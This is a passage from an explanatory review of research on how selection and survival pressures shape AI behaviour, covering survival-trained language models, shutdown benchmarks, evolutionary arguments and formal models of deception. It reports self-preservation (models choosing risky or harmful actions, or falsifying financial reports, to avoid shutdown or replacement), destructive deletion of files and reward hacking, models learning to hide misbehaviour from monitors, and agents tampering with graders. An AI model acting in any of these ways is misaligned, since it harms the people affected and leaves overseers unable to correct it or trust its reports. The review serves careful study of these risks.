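The lineage with all the data improved the most, but more than half of its gain came from a single round of training. From version 3 to version 9 it stayed around 13 per cent. Its skills carried over to simulated Windows systems, where version 13 freed 15.7 per cent of the space, compared with 3.6 per cent for the original model.

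Dodgson and colleagues consider the lineage that used the latest three datasets their breakthrough, because it improved without a growing store of data. They conclude that such improvement can continue indefinitely. But this lineage had reached 8.7 per cent by version 8 and was at 9.0 per cent at version 13, and that difference is well within the intervals.

They also point out that the last version of the lineage trained only on recent data freed more than half as much space as the last version of the lineage trained on all the data, which had four times as much to train on. The amount of data is uncertain, because the published training settings include a limit of 17,000 examples and the larger dataset had 60,000 rows. However, all three lineages followed the same rule up to version 5. By then, the recent-data lineage was freeing 6.2 per cent and the all-data lineage 12.8 per cent, already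 a ratio of about a half, so most of the gap opened before the rules differed. With one lineage per rule, nobody can separate the effect of the rule from luck. The intervals don't help with this, because they measure how much one version's results vary between tests.

The lineage trained on the best three datasets peaked at 11.6 per cent and then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that choosing peak results mixed strategies that had worked in different circumstances, while the model lost the basic skills connecting them. They take two poor versions in a row as evidence of a real decline. But versions 12 and 13 trained on the same three datasets, so version 13 was close to a repeat of version 12. Its result confirms that those datasets produce a poor model, not that the decline would have continued.

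The paper is also unclear about what "best" means. One passage defines it as the highest share of code that ran successfully, a heading refers to the most space freed, and a formal definition picks the three runs with the largest gains. The datasets listed for each version match the share of working code up to version 9, but from version 10 they match neither that measure nor the space freed. A computer could apply any of these definitions without further judgement, but readers cannot tell which one produced the collapse.

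### Whether storage avoids the problem of proxies

Dodgson and colleagues argue that their system eliminates proxies because storage is a physical resource that an agent could use to keep copies of itself. They conclude that reward hacking cannot last, because an agent that exploited the measure without helping itself persist would use up what it needs to survive.

An advantage of this measurement is that code gains no space by only looking convincing, and the model has no human or AI judge to please. The rule also prevents exploits like the cleaning robot's, emptying its bag to pick up the same dust again, because a run that only fills up storage loses space and never becomes training data.

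However, the researchers still gave the model an explicit goal. In the system prompt, they told it to discover and free up space for future backups, and in later prompts they asked it for strategies and told it to carry them out. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary progress at following instructions. The researchers did not test the loop without these instructions.

A gain in space also acts as a reward, even though the researchers avoid the word in their formal description. Let *S* be 1 for a run that gains space and 0 for any other, and let *π* be the probability that the model produces a particular run. The slope of the model's overall chance of gaining space is

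*∇P(gain) = average of S × ∇log π(run)*

with the average taken over the model's own runs. Training a model to reproduce its successful runs moves the weights in this same direction. A reinforcement learning algorithm that gave a reward of 1 for any gain would do so too. The match is only approximate here, because the data also came from earlier versions, but the chance of gaining space is still an objective function in all but name. It differs slightly from what the researchers reported, since a run that frees one megabyte passes the filter as easily as one that frees 20 gigabytes.

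Storage is also a proxy for survival. The researchers never removed a version for running out of space, and they replaced each one when enough data had accumulated, however well it was doing. If a version made its network unusable, they generated a new network and the version carried on. An agent that wrecked the only computers it could run on would not survive, but a version that wrecked its network in this experiment lost nothing, so the penalty that was supposed to make reward hacking unstable was missing.

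The selection rule also does not account for harm to other people's data. If one run deletes two gigabytes of temporary files and another deletes two gigabytes of family photographs that exist nowhere else, both gain the same amount of space and both become training data. Dodgson and colleagues expected some destructive code, and wanted to see how long the model would take to unlearn its trained refusal to write it. Nobody owned the files in their simulated networks. On a real computer, a run could gain space by destroying files the owner wanted to keep, which would be reward hacking. Designers could discard runs that did damage, but they would first have to define damage, and the environment was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

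### Language models that reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied survival more literally, using tiny language models that produce offspring. The models shared a fixed amount of compute, and a model succeeded only if its offspring could also reproduce. In one population, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations.

In another population, Hintze selected parents by how fast they replicated instead of by how many working offspring they left. A mutant that skipped most of the work of replication was so fast that it took over. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Speed was a proxy for reproduction, and the strategy that exploited it eliminated itself, as the argument about storage predicts. But it also eliminated the rest of the population, so a designer could not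 rely on this kind of instability for protection.

Selection for copying also did nothing to preserve other abilities. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions correctly at the start, but its answers had no effect on selection, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84. These models were thousands of times smaller than the one Dodgson and colleagues trained. Hintze found that breeding populations of even a small modern language model is too expensive for now.

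### Why the code stopped working first time

During data generation, two of the storage-trained lineages stopped writing code that worked at the first attempt. In the lineage with all the data, first-attempt success rose from 11 per cent to 55 per cent by version 3, then fell to zero at version 6 and stayed there. The lineage with the best three datasets began at 21 per cent and also stayed at zero from version 6. Yet in the lineage with all the data, the share of code blocks that ran successfully rose from 21 to 85 per cent. This share presumably includes blocks that ran only after the model had corrected them.

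Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail on purpose. Correcting an error carried no penalty, and an error message can contain useful information about an unfamiliar computer. A model could therefore write a quick first draft, learn from the error and reach a better solution sooner than by trying to get everything right at once. The researchers stress that they never told the models to do this.

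A simpler explanation is that runs with errors supply more training data. A run without errors produces three rows, for exploration, strategy and execution. If the model needs all three corrections at both coding steps, the run produces nine rows, and every row receives the same credit. If a short script works immediately, a long one works only after three corrections, and both free some space, the short script enters the training data once and the long one enters it four times in slightly different versions. The next model would see more examples of the long, error-prone style, including the faulty first draft. Its scripts could then fail more often on the first attempt, even if the error messages were useless.

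Neither explanation fits all the results. The lineage with the latest three datasets used the same method of counting rows, but its first-attempt success rate fluctuated between zero and 23 per cent from version 2 onwards. In the lineage with all the data, version 11 never succeeded at the first attempt while generating data, but did so 35 per cent of the time in the separate tests. A settled habit of failing first, whatever its cause, should have appeared in both settings.

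An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping only one row per coding step and checking whether first-attempt success recovered. The researchers could also compare how much space the models later gained after runs with and without early errors. They report neither test. The explanation based on row counts is easier to accept for now because it follows from the selection rule and does not require the models to have planned anything.

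### Telling a model that it faces shutdown

Dodgson and colleagues did not test whether their trained models would resist shutdown. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests existing models for similar behaviour, without training them on survival. Its benchmark, SurvivalBench, has 1,000 cases. Each combines one of 20 fields, such as healthcare or public policy, with one of ten roles for an AI system and one of five crises, such as the arrival of a better competitor. The model chooses between a safe action, which is lawful and ethical but may lead to its shutdown, and a risky one, which keeps it running through deception or harm to people. A language model wrote the cases. Human reviewers accepted 84 per cent, and the researchers corrected the rest.

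Lu and colleagues asked each model to make two choices in the same reply, one with the "superficial" thoughts it would show users and one with "inner" thoughts nobody else would know. They tested 20 models three times each. The table gives average results for seven of them, in per cent.

| Model | Risky choice shown to users | Risky "inner" choice | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
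| Grok-4 | 2.7 | 68.2 | 17.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3 | 56.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9 | 43.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 25.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.6 |

All seven date from 2025, and developers have since released more capable models, so these rates may not describe current systems.

Lu and colleagues conclude that powerful models are strongly inclined to protect themselves and often hide it. But asking a model for both public and secret thoughts encourages it to make the two different, as a novelist would. Three small models chose the risky action in 25.8, 45.9 and 14.0 per cent of cases when asked for an "inner" choice alongside a public one, but in only 8.2, 4.1 and 6.3 per cent when asked for a single choice. Qwen3-30B-Thinking reversed the expected pattern, making risky choices in public and safe ones in secret,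 which is hard to explain if the secret answer reveals a hidden motive. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks.

The researchers also checked whether the models chose risky actions only because the cases described them. In one version, they replaced both actions with a general choice between self-preservation and following laws and ethics. Most models then made the risky "inner" choice more often. In another version, they gave five models 50 cases with no choices at all, and the models proposed harmful actions in 70 to 94 per cent of them. So the models did not need a particular action to be suggested. Both versions still asked for secret thoughts and kept the threat. The researchers report no matching cases without a threat, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the behaviour the threat caused.

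In a smaller experiment, four models each played the financial manager of a fictional company and reported its results for five years in a row, with five repetitions per model. The researchers told each model that repeated losses would lead to its replacement and that nobody monitored what it did with the original records. None of the models falsified a report in the two profitable years. In the third year of losses, three models falsified the report in four of the five repetitions, and the fourth did so in two.

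This shows that the models could do the job correctly, but it does not isolate the effect of the threat. A manager has no reason to invent a profit in a profitable year, whether or not its position is at risk. The missing comparison is a year of losses with no threat of replacement. The later years are also not independent of the earlier ones, because a model that had already falsified one report might keep doing so to stay consistent.

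Other tests suggest that a model might protect itself in order to finish its task. When Lu and colleagues added a few sentences saying that the mission mattered most and that a model could no longer help after shutdown, Qwen3-8B's rate of risky choices rose from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. Emphasising the model's benefits to society raised it only to 14.6 per cent. Survival was also a means of finishing a task for the program that stayed on because it still had files to sort.

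The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity that differed between replies that showed self-preservation and replies that did not. Strengthening this pattern in Qwen3-8B raised the rate of risky choices from 8.8 to 29.2 per cent, and weakening it by the same amount lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent. This is better evidence that the pattern influences risky choices than a correlation would be. But similar changes to two other small models shifted their rates by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

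### Language models in a world with too little food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for resources. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and food provides 50. At each step, a language model receives a description of an agent's surroundings and selects the agent's action. The researchers did not tell the agents to survive, but they explained in the prompt that an agent without energy dies, and that agents can share energy or kill others to take theirs.

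In the harshest test, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of the trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of the trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's rate of attack fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's did not change. (The paper's table shows Gemini-2.5-Flash attacking only without the added sentence, but the text describes the opposite.) The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The result is also consistent with GPT-4o continuing two kinds of story, one in which starvation leads to violence and one in which it does not.

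The samples also appear to be small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in twelve.

Another experiment had a better control. The researchers instructed each agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one condition the path was safe, and in the other it led through poison that the prompt described as deadly. The table shows what percentage of the time the agents followed the instruction.

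| Model | Safe route | Poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 33.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 100 |

The danger clearly affected some models, but a model that avoided the poison did not necessarily value survival. It may only have expected that dying on the way would make it fail at the task.

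Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models made some kind of survival-oriented decisions, but the two experiments together do not suggest a single survival instinct. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half of the trials with no food and GPT-4.1 never attacked, yet both always walked into the poison when instructed to. The researchers' conclusion is also hard to disprove, because they count attacking, sharing and reproducing as different survival strategies, and almost anything an agent does in this world affects whether someone survives.

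### Training on survival and prompting with a threat

Training on survival changes a model's weights according to the outcomes of its earlier behaviour, and this can happen without the model detecting a threat. A threat in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's response depends on its earlier training, which may not have included any selection for survival. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, so a model trained to predict that writing learns to produce such reasoning.

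An experiment with prompts can show what a particular model does in a described situation and, if a matching case leaves out the threat, how much difference the threat makes. It cannot show that selection for survival produced the behaviour. A training experiment can show which behaviour selection produces, but a model's success at that behaviour does not show whether it would also protect itself. The storage-trained models became better at freeing space, which was both the task in their prompt and the condition for entering the training data. The prompt also mentioned future backups, so Dodgson and colleagues combined training on a stand-in for survival with a suggestion about why storage mattered.

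Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by testing a model on the same shutdown cases, with and without a threat, before and after training it on survival. They would also need a comparison model trained on an equal number of successful runs at an unrelated task, because any further training might change a model's answers. If only the survival-trained model became more willing to harm people to avoid shutdown, survival training would be the likely cause.

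Such cases would become less informative if developers used the results to decide which models to keep. A model could then pass by behaving differently in tests, as Avida's organisms did when they stopped copying themselves in the test environment. Developers already keep some deployed models in service and withdraw others, and this selection can change which behaviours persist even if no prompt refers to survival.

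## AI systems selected by developers, markets and each other

Developers release some language models and withdraw others, customers switch to the ones they prefer, and engineers build new systems from the code, data and outputs of successful ones. The selection rule is the combined effect of these decisions, although no developer trains a model to survive in the market. Nobody could carry out this rule as a procedure, because buyers apply different standards and change their minds. Researchers disagree about which traits this selection favours, including whether it will produce AI systems that spread in ways that harm people.

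### The case that competition favours selfishness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if no developer wants that.

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions to support the first premise. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different tasks and set different limits on what they may do. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers copy weights, adjust existing models, reuse successful designs and datasets, or let one system learn from another's behaviour. Some variants spread more than others because more people adopt them.

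Meeting these conditions shows only that some selection takes place. Hendrycks (2024), in slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, says the strength of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is. The 2023 paper describes a future in which programs copy and edit themselves so quickly that millions or billions of AI generations pass within a human lifetime. That would require AI systems to produce their successors largely by themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations now pass per human generation.

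The second premise depends on what "selfish" means. In the slides, Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it acts in ways that spread it, or systems like it, at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, counts an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers as selfish. It also counts a system that helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. A system can be selfish in this sense without valuing its own survival, so its selfishness is not by itself evidence that it would resist shutdown.

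Hendrycks uses a fictional story to explain how competition could favour such behaviour. A company's AI system writes good advertisements for a year, so the company stops checking them. Then the company stops giving detailed instructions and just asks for a new campaign. Eventually it gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose out to those that do.

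Companies also decide how tightly to restrict their systems. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall. The size of its advantage depends on the penalties. If an illegal shortcut earns 100 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a fine, taking it gains 50 on average when the fine is 1,000 and loses 50 when the fine is 3,000. Hendrycks also considers a system that risks getting caught only when the fines do not exceed the profits. It would take the shortcut when the fine is 1,000 and obey the law when it is 3,000. Larger fines therefore weaken the selection pressure for breaking the law, but they remove it only if they make every crime unprofitable.

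Animals often help one another, so Hendrycks also has to explain why selection would not favour AI systems that help people. The slides cover the main biological and economic reasons for cooperation.

| Reason for helping | How it works | Why Hendrycks expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet repeatedly and return favours | Advanced AI systems gain nothing by returning people's favours |
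| Reputation | Helpful individuals are likelier to receive help | People's help is no longer worth having |
| Kin selection | Individuals help relatives, who share their genes | AI systems have little information in common with people |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups do better than others | AI systems favour other AI systems and exclude people |
| Trade | Both sides gain from an exchange | People have less to offer as AI systems become more advanced |

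Most of these reasons fail only when AI systems no longer need people. AI systems now depend on people for hardware, electricity and money, so a developer or customer can still reward a helpful system. Hendrycks's claim is about what happens as that dependence disappears.

The slides also describe generalised Darwinian selection as maximising the logarithm of the "space-time volume" of a piece of information, which is roughly how many copies exist and for how long. This measure has the same weakness as the combined reward for spreading genes, since a model with a million copies that lasts a month would rank above one with a thousand copies that lasts 20 years. The market also does not reliably increase it for any given model, because a better competitor can replace a model that was spreading well the year before.

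Hendrycks suggests several remedies, including designing AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting their actions, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. In his view, one developer's well-designed system is not enough, because less altruistic systems from other developers would outcompete it.

### Natural selection or domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They note that dog breeding does too, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds. The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, while Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild species, where selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich therefore think Hendrycks's argument shifts between two meanings of "natural selection", a broad one that covers AI development and a narrow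 one that predicts selfishness.

Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI systems domesticated by this standard. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself. Even when developers use evolutionary algorithms, people decide when to start and stop them. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance,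 much as owners kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people.

A domesticated system can still be dangerous, because domestication only means that the result of selection depends on what the breeders want. An army that keeps only the most lethal weapons, for example, has complete control over their reproduction and selects for lethality.

Boudry and Friederich also think AI development is only marginally Darwinian, using a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Most animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, with small random changes. By contrast, AI developers borrow ideas from one another's products, redesign whole systems at once, and have some idea of what a change will do. This borrowing leaves no clearly separate family lines for selection to act on. But it can also spread a harmful trait faster. If one company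 finds that a more manipulative model keeps customers longer, its competitors can copy the method without waiting for their own models to evolve it.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a capable system might work out what its breeders are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They agree that a selfish system would try this, but reply that the objection does not explain how the system became selfish. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

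Their reply works better against the story of a selfish schemer than against concealment that nobody intends. Charles Ofria's test favoured Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves while being tested, although they had no motives. A developer's tests could favour hidden faults in AI systems in the same way. Whether such faults build up over many generations depends on how much the tests miss, a question formal models can address.

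Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems might begin to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", and if their copies also varied, blind selection could take over. They agree with Hendrycks that this would gravely endanger human societies, because systems shaped this way might resist being switched off. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory and the winners get to copy themselves, so that selection would be for survival alone.

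They doubt, however, that escaping human control would always lead to blind selection. An intelligent system could plan its own successors, and they see no reason a superintelligent one would leave its evolution to chance. But planning does not stop selection. If many systems plan their successors and some plans lead to more copies than others, the systems with those plans become more common, even if none intended it.

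### Whether customers select for safety

Companies are the breeders of AI systems, and competition could force them to select for traits they would rather avoid. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting lawsuits contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics predicted that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous reactors.

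Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences between AI and technologies such as aeroplanes and nuclear reactors. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand how aeroplanes and reactors work, but often cannot explain what a neural network does. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use of AI will bring many kinds of tests and regulations, each adding a selection pressure that people have chosen. They also note that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing what genes were. The results were sometimes harmful, such as potato plants that turned poisonous, but farmers still chose which plants and animals to breed.

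The potato example also shows the limits of this reply. A breeder who selects for large potatoes without testing for poison may get large, poisonous ones. Aviation is an unusually favourable comparison because the customers are among those who die when a plane is unsafe. By contrast, a company may profit when its AI system deceives a competitor's customers, so its satisfaction with the product does not protect anyone else. Boudry and Friederich allow for this when they say that competition need not erode safety "provided that" consumer preferences, regulation and liability determine the selection pressures. Nuclear power was strictly regulated. The histories of aviation and nuclear power show that competition and safety are compatible under the right rules, but AI companies may not face such rules.

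### Selection for pleasing people

Francis Heylighen goes further than Boudry and Friederich and expects selection to make AI systems the opposite of selfish. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that organisms have drives because they have to keep rebuilding themselves, and those that did it badly died out. A language model does not maintain itself. It produces answers for people, and data centre staff keep it powered. People select technologies by how well they satisfy users' preferences. Training adds to this pressure, because developers adjust models to give answers that people approve of.

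Heylighen therefore expects AI systems to be submissive, or sycophantic, slavishly pleasing their users. A chatbot that agrees with everything can confirm unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions. Heylighen cites reports of users who developed paranoia or psychosis, or killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their thinking.

Heylighen and Hendrycks disagree partly about definitions. A chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them, even though this harms them, is selfish by Hendrycks's definition because it spreads by harming others, but submissive by Heylighen's. The two accounts still predict different behaviour in some situations. If a user wants to switch the chatbot off, a flatterer can be expected to agree, while a system that selection had shaped to persist might try to change the user's mind.

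Heylighen's argument applies better to a chatbot that answers one question at a time than to an agent that works for weeks on a long project. The agent can be useful only if it keeps running, so users who select for usefulness may also select for persistence. In shutdown tests by Lu and colleagues, a small model chose self-preservation far more often after reading that the mission mattered most. A model can make this choice without having evolved a drive to survive.

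### Deception that helps a system reproduce

Harris built a mathematical model that includes the kind of gradual change Boudry and Friederich doubt. In the model, each program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors get. That amount is the program's fitness. A program never appears twice, so the population moves outward along the branches of an endless tree, whereas biological mutations could in principle reverse.

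Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than its parent, there are no better programs to select. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The best program so far then always remains available, and Harris proves that almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable program. A developer could approximate this arrangement by keeping old versions in the competition instead of deleting them.

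Harris then splits fitness into two parts:

*f = f_C + f_D*

Here *f_C* is the part of a program's fitness that comes from real capability, and *f_D* is the part that comes from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Suppose an honest program scores 8 for capability and 0 for deception, while a less capable one scores 7 and 3. Their total fitness is 8 and 10. If their successors resemble them, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. After ten generations the ratio is about nine times what it was at the start, although the deceptive program does the job less well.

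Of two equally deceptive programs, the more capable one would do better. Selection moves the population toward the highest possible total of capability and deception, and that total is highest when both are at their maximum. This can happen even if none of the programs is selfish at the start, as long as evaluators give more computing power to programs that mislead them.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In Harris's model, programs inherit capability and deception separately, so any level of one can occur with any level of the other. If deceiving people took resources away from useful work, a program might be unable to reach the highest levels of both, and selection would favour whichever mixture gave the best total. If evaluators often caught deceptive programs and cut their computing power, *f_D* would be negative for those programs and selection would act against them. The model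 also leaves out communication between programs, merging of their code, and changes in how people respond to them.

Harris suggests that people could reduce the pressure towards deception by allocating computing power according to an objective criterion, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs would then have no human judges to mislead. They could still hack the reward, however, and many qualities people want from AI systems, such as honesty when giving advice, are hard to measure without human judgment.

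Even complete success at raising fitness might not be safe. Harris's proof shows that almost all programs end up near maximum fitness, but a few may not. If a single badly behaved program could cause a catastrophe, the expected result could be terrible however good the rest were.

In the model, each program's fitness does not depend on its competitors, so there is a fixed measure for selection to increase. An organisation that allocated computing power by a constant standard would meet this condition, but a market usually would not, because customers compare competing products.

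### Selection through imperfect tests

Developers usually test a model before deciding whether to release it. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens to a population when such tests determine which models reproduce. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", pieces of information that influence its behaviour. Every belief has two numbers, an alignment signal for how good it looks on a test and a true value for how much good it does in the world. Each test question brings out a few of a model's beliefs, and the model's score depends on their alignment signals. Models with higher scores are more likely to have offspring, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

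Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm. No intention to deceive is necessary. In the simplest version, the correlation *ρ* between the two numbers represents how well the test detects real value. Before selection begins, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

*1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π*

This is 25 per cent if the test is unrelated to true value (*ρ* = 0), about 10 per cent if *ρ* is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect (*ρ* = 1).

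Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. With an uninformative test, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 35 per cent, up from an expected 25 per cent at the start. Selection kept beliefs that looked good, and half of such beliefs are harmful when the test is uninformative. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained. The average true value was −0.03 with the uninformative test and 0.40 with the perfect one, but final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 at every setting, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told the two populations apart.

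Applying a test more strictly does not help much if the test measures the wrong thing. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the populations settle sooner but barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19 and 21 per cent.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the final population. Eicher calls this troubling, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The centre of the neutral cluster lies close to the line between helpful and harmful, so some neutral beliefs also count as deceptive, and the true increase is probably smaller.

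In the most complex versions, beliefs could mutate, evaluators could improve, and the test could change over time. Deception fell significantly without lowering alignment scores only when Eicher combined all three. That fits Ofria's experience with Avida, where changing the test helped but did not solve the problem.

These results apply best to harm that customers never notice or that falls on someone else. In a real market, unlike in Eicher's populations, people abandon some harmful products after using them, so true value affects which models survive.

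### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour helpful AI systems even when helping puts those systems at a disadvantage. They cite Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) among those who consider whether humans and AI are entering a new kind of evolutionary relationship. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao's model shows that such dependence is not enough for selection to favour helpfulness.

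In the model, a lineage is a group of AI systems that share an inherited pattern of behaviour. Each system can take an aligned action, which helps people but uses up resources, or a self-directed action, which uses everything for its own replication. People can give extra resources to systems, but sometimes reward the wrong ones. The main terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | The fraction of its resources that a system gives up to help people |
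| *s* | The chance that people reward an aligned system; the chance for a self-directed system is 1 − *s* |
| *r* | 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two chances |
| *B* | The size of the reward, as a fraction of the copies a self-directed system normally makes |

In a normal generation, a self-directed system makes *m* copies from its own resources. With the rewards included, it makes *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) copies on average, and an aligned system makes *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*). The aligned system does at least as well when

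*rB ≥ c*

If people also target their help at aligned systems (*s* above 1/2), selection makes the whole population aligned. Suppose helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources and people reward aligned systems with probability 0.8. Then *r* is 0.6, and the reward must be worth at least 17 per cent of a system's normal output. If the probability is 0.55, *r* is 0.1 and the reward must be worth at least 100 per cent. If people reward both kinds equally, *r* is zero and no reward is large enough.

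Butler's argument fails because of the last case. Suppose helpful AI systems make people richer, and people then spend more on AI of every kind. All lineages benefit, but only the helpful ones have used resources to produce that benefit, so the others spread faster. The condition for helpfulness to spread resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with accurate targeting of the benefit in place of kinship.

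Selection can favour some alignment even when *rB* is less than *c*. Lo and Zhao assume that each generation has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a hardware failure, that affects every copy in a lineage. People can restore systems afterwards, and if they prefer aligned ones, helping people works like insurance. Growth multiplies over generations, so a lineage can gain in the long run by giving up some copies in good times to avoid a disaster in bad ones. If people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of aligned actions that selection favours is

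*p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r*

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here *h_A* is a lineage's capacity to restore itself and *h_H* is people's capacity to restore it. The subtracted terms represent human help that goes to the wrong systems and recovery that needs no human help.

With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a cost of 10 per cent, the share is 20 per cent if people target perfectly and systems cannot restore themselves. It falls to zero if people's accuracy drops to about 86 per cent or, even with perfect targeting, once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. The insurance can therefore disappear long before AI systems are fully independent.

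It also depends on copies in the same lineage acting differently. If all copies in a given generation always did the same thing, mixing the two actions would offer no protection, and selection would generally favour either full alignment or none. This assumption matters because copies of one language model have the same weights and may well behave alike.

Partial alignment may not be enough for people to flourish. In the model, aligned actions help the human population grow and self-directed actions harm it. If an aligned action does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, AI activity benefits people overall only when more than half of it is aligned, so 20 per cent is far too little. The harm grows as AI systems become more numerous. Lo and Zhao find that this harm cannot eliminate humanity as long as the systems depend entirely on people for restoration, because a shrinking population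 would restore fewer of them.

People may also stop limiting their help to beneficial AI systems. Checking which systems are really beneficial takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the checks, so people who skip them do better than those who make them. Similarly, self-directed AI systems do better than aligned ones when people reward both equally.

### How far a breeder's control reaches

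People can also punish systems they judge to be self-directed by restricting where anyone may use them. Lo and Zhao find that this favours real compliance only within a range of penalties. Suppose a lineage loses 10 points by complying and 20 by evading inspection altogether, and that inspectors penalise 5 per cent of compliant systems and 80 per cent of self-directed ones. If the penalty is below about 13 points, self-direction has the smallest expected loss. Between about 13 and 200, compliance does. Above 200, evasion does, because compliant systems lose too much from being wrongly penalised.

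Lo and Zhao cite two cases in which penalties or scores led to unwanted behaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In a 2026 capabilities test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

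Both cases support the claim that a breeder gets what the score rewards, which can differ from what the breeder wants. Neither involved market selection between generations of models. Baker and colleagues trained models directly, and the OpenAI agents were already trained when the test began. The cases therefore show how control can fail at a single step, but not whether the failures accumulate or developers correct them before the next release.

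In Lo and Zhao's model, a population that became aligned under restrictions gradually loses its alignment after people lift the restrictions, unless targeted rewards still make helping worthwhile.

### Observations that could decide between these accounts

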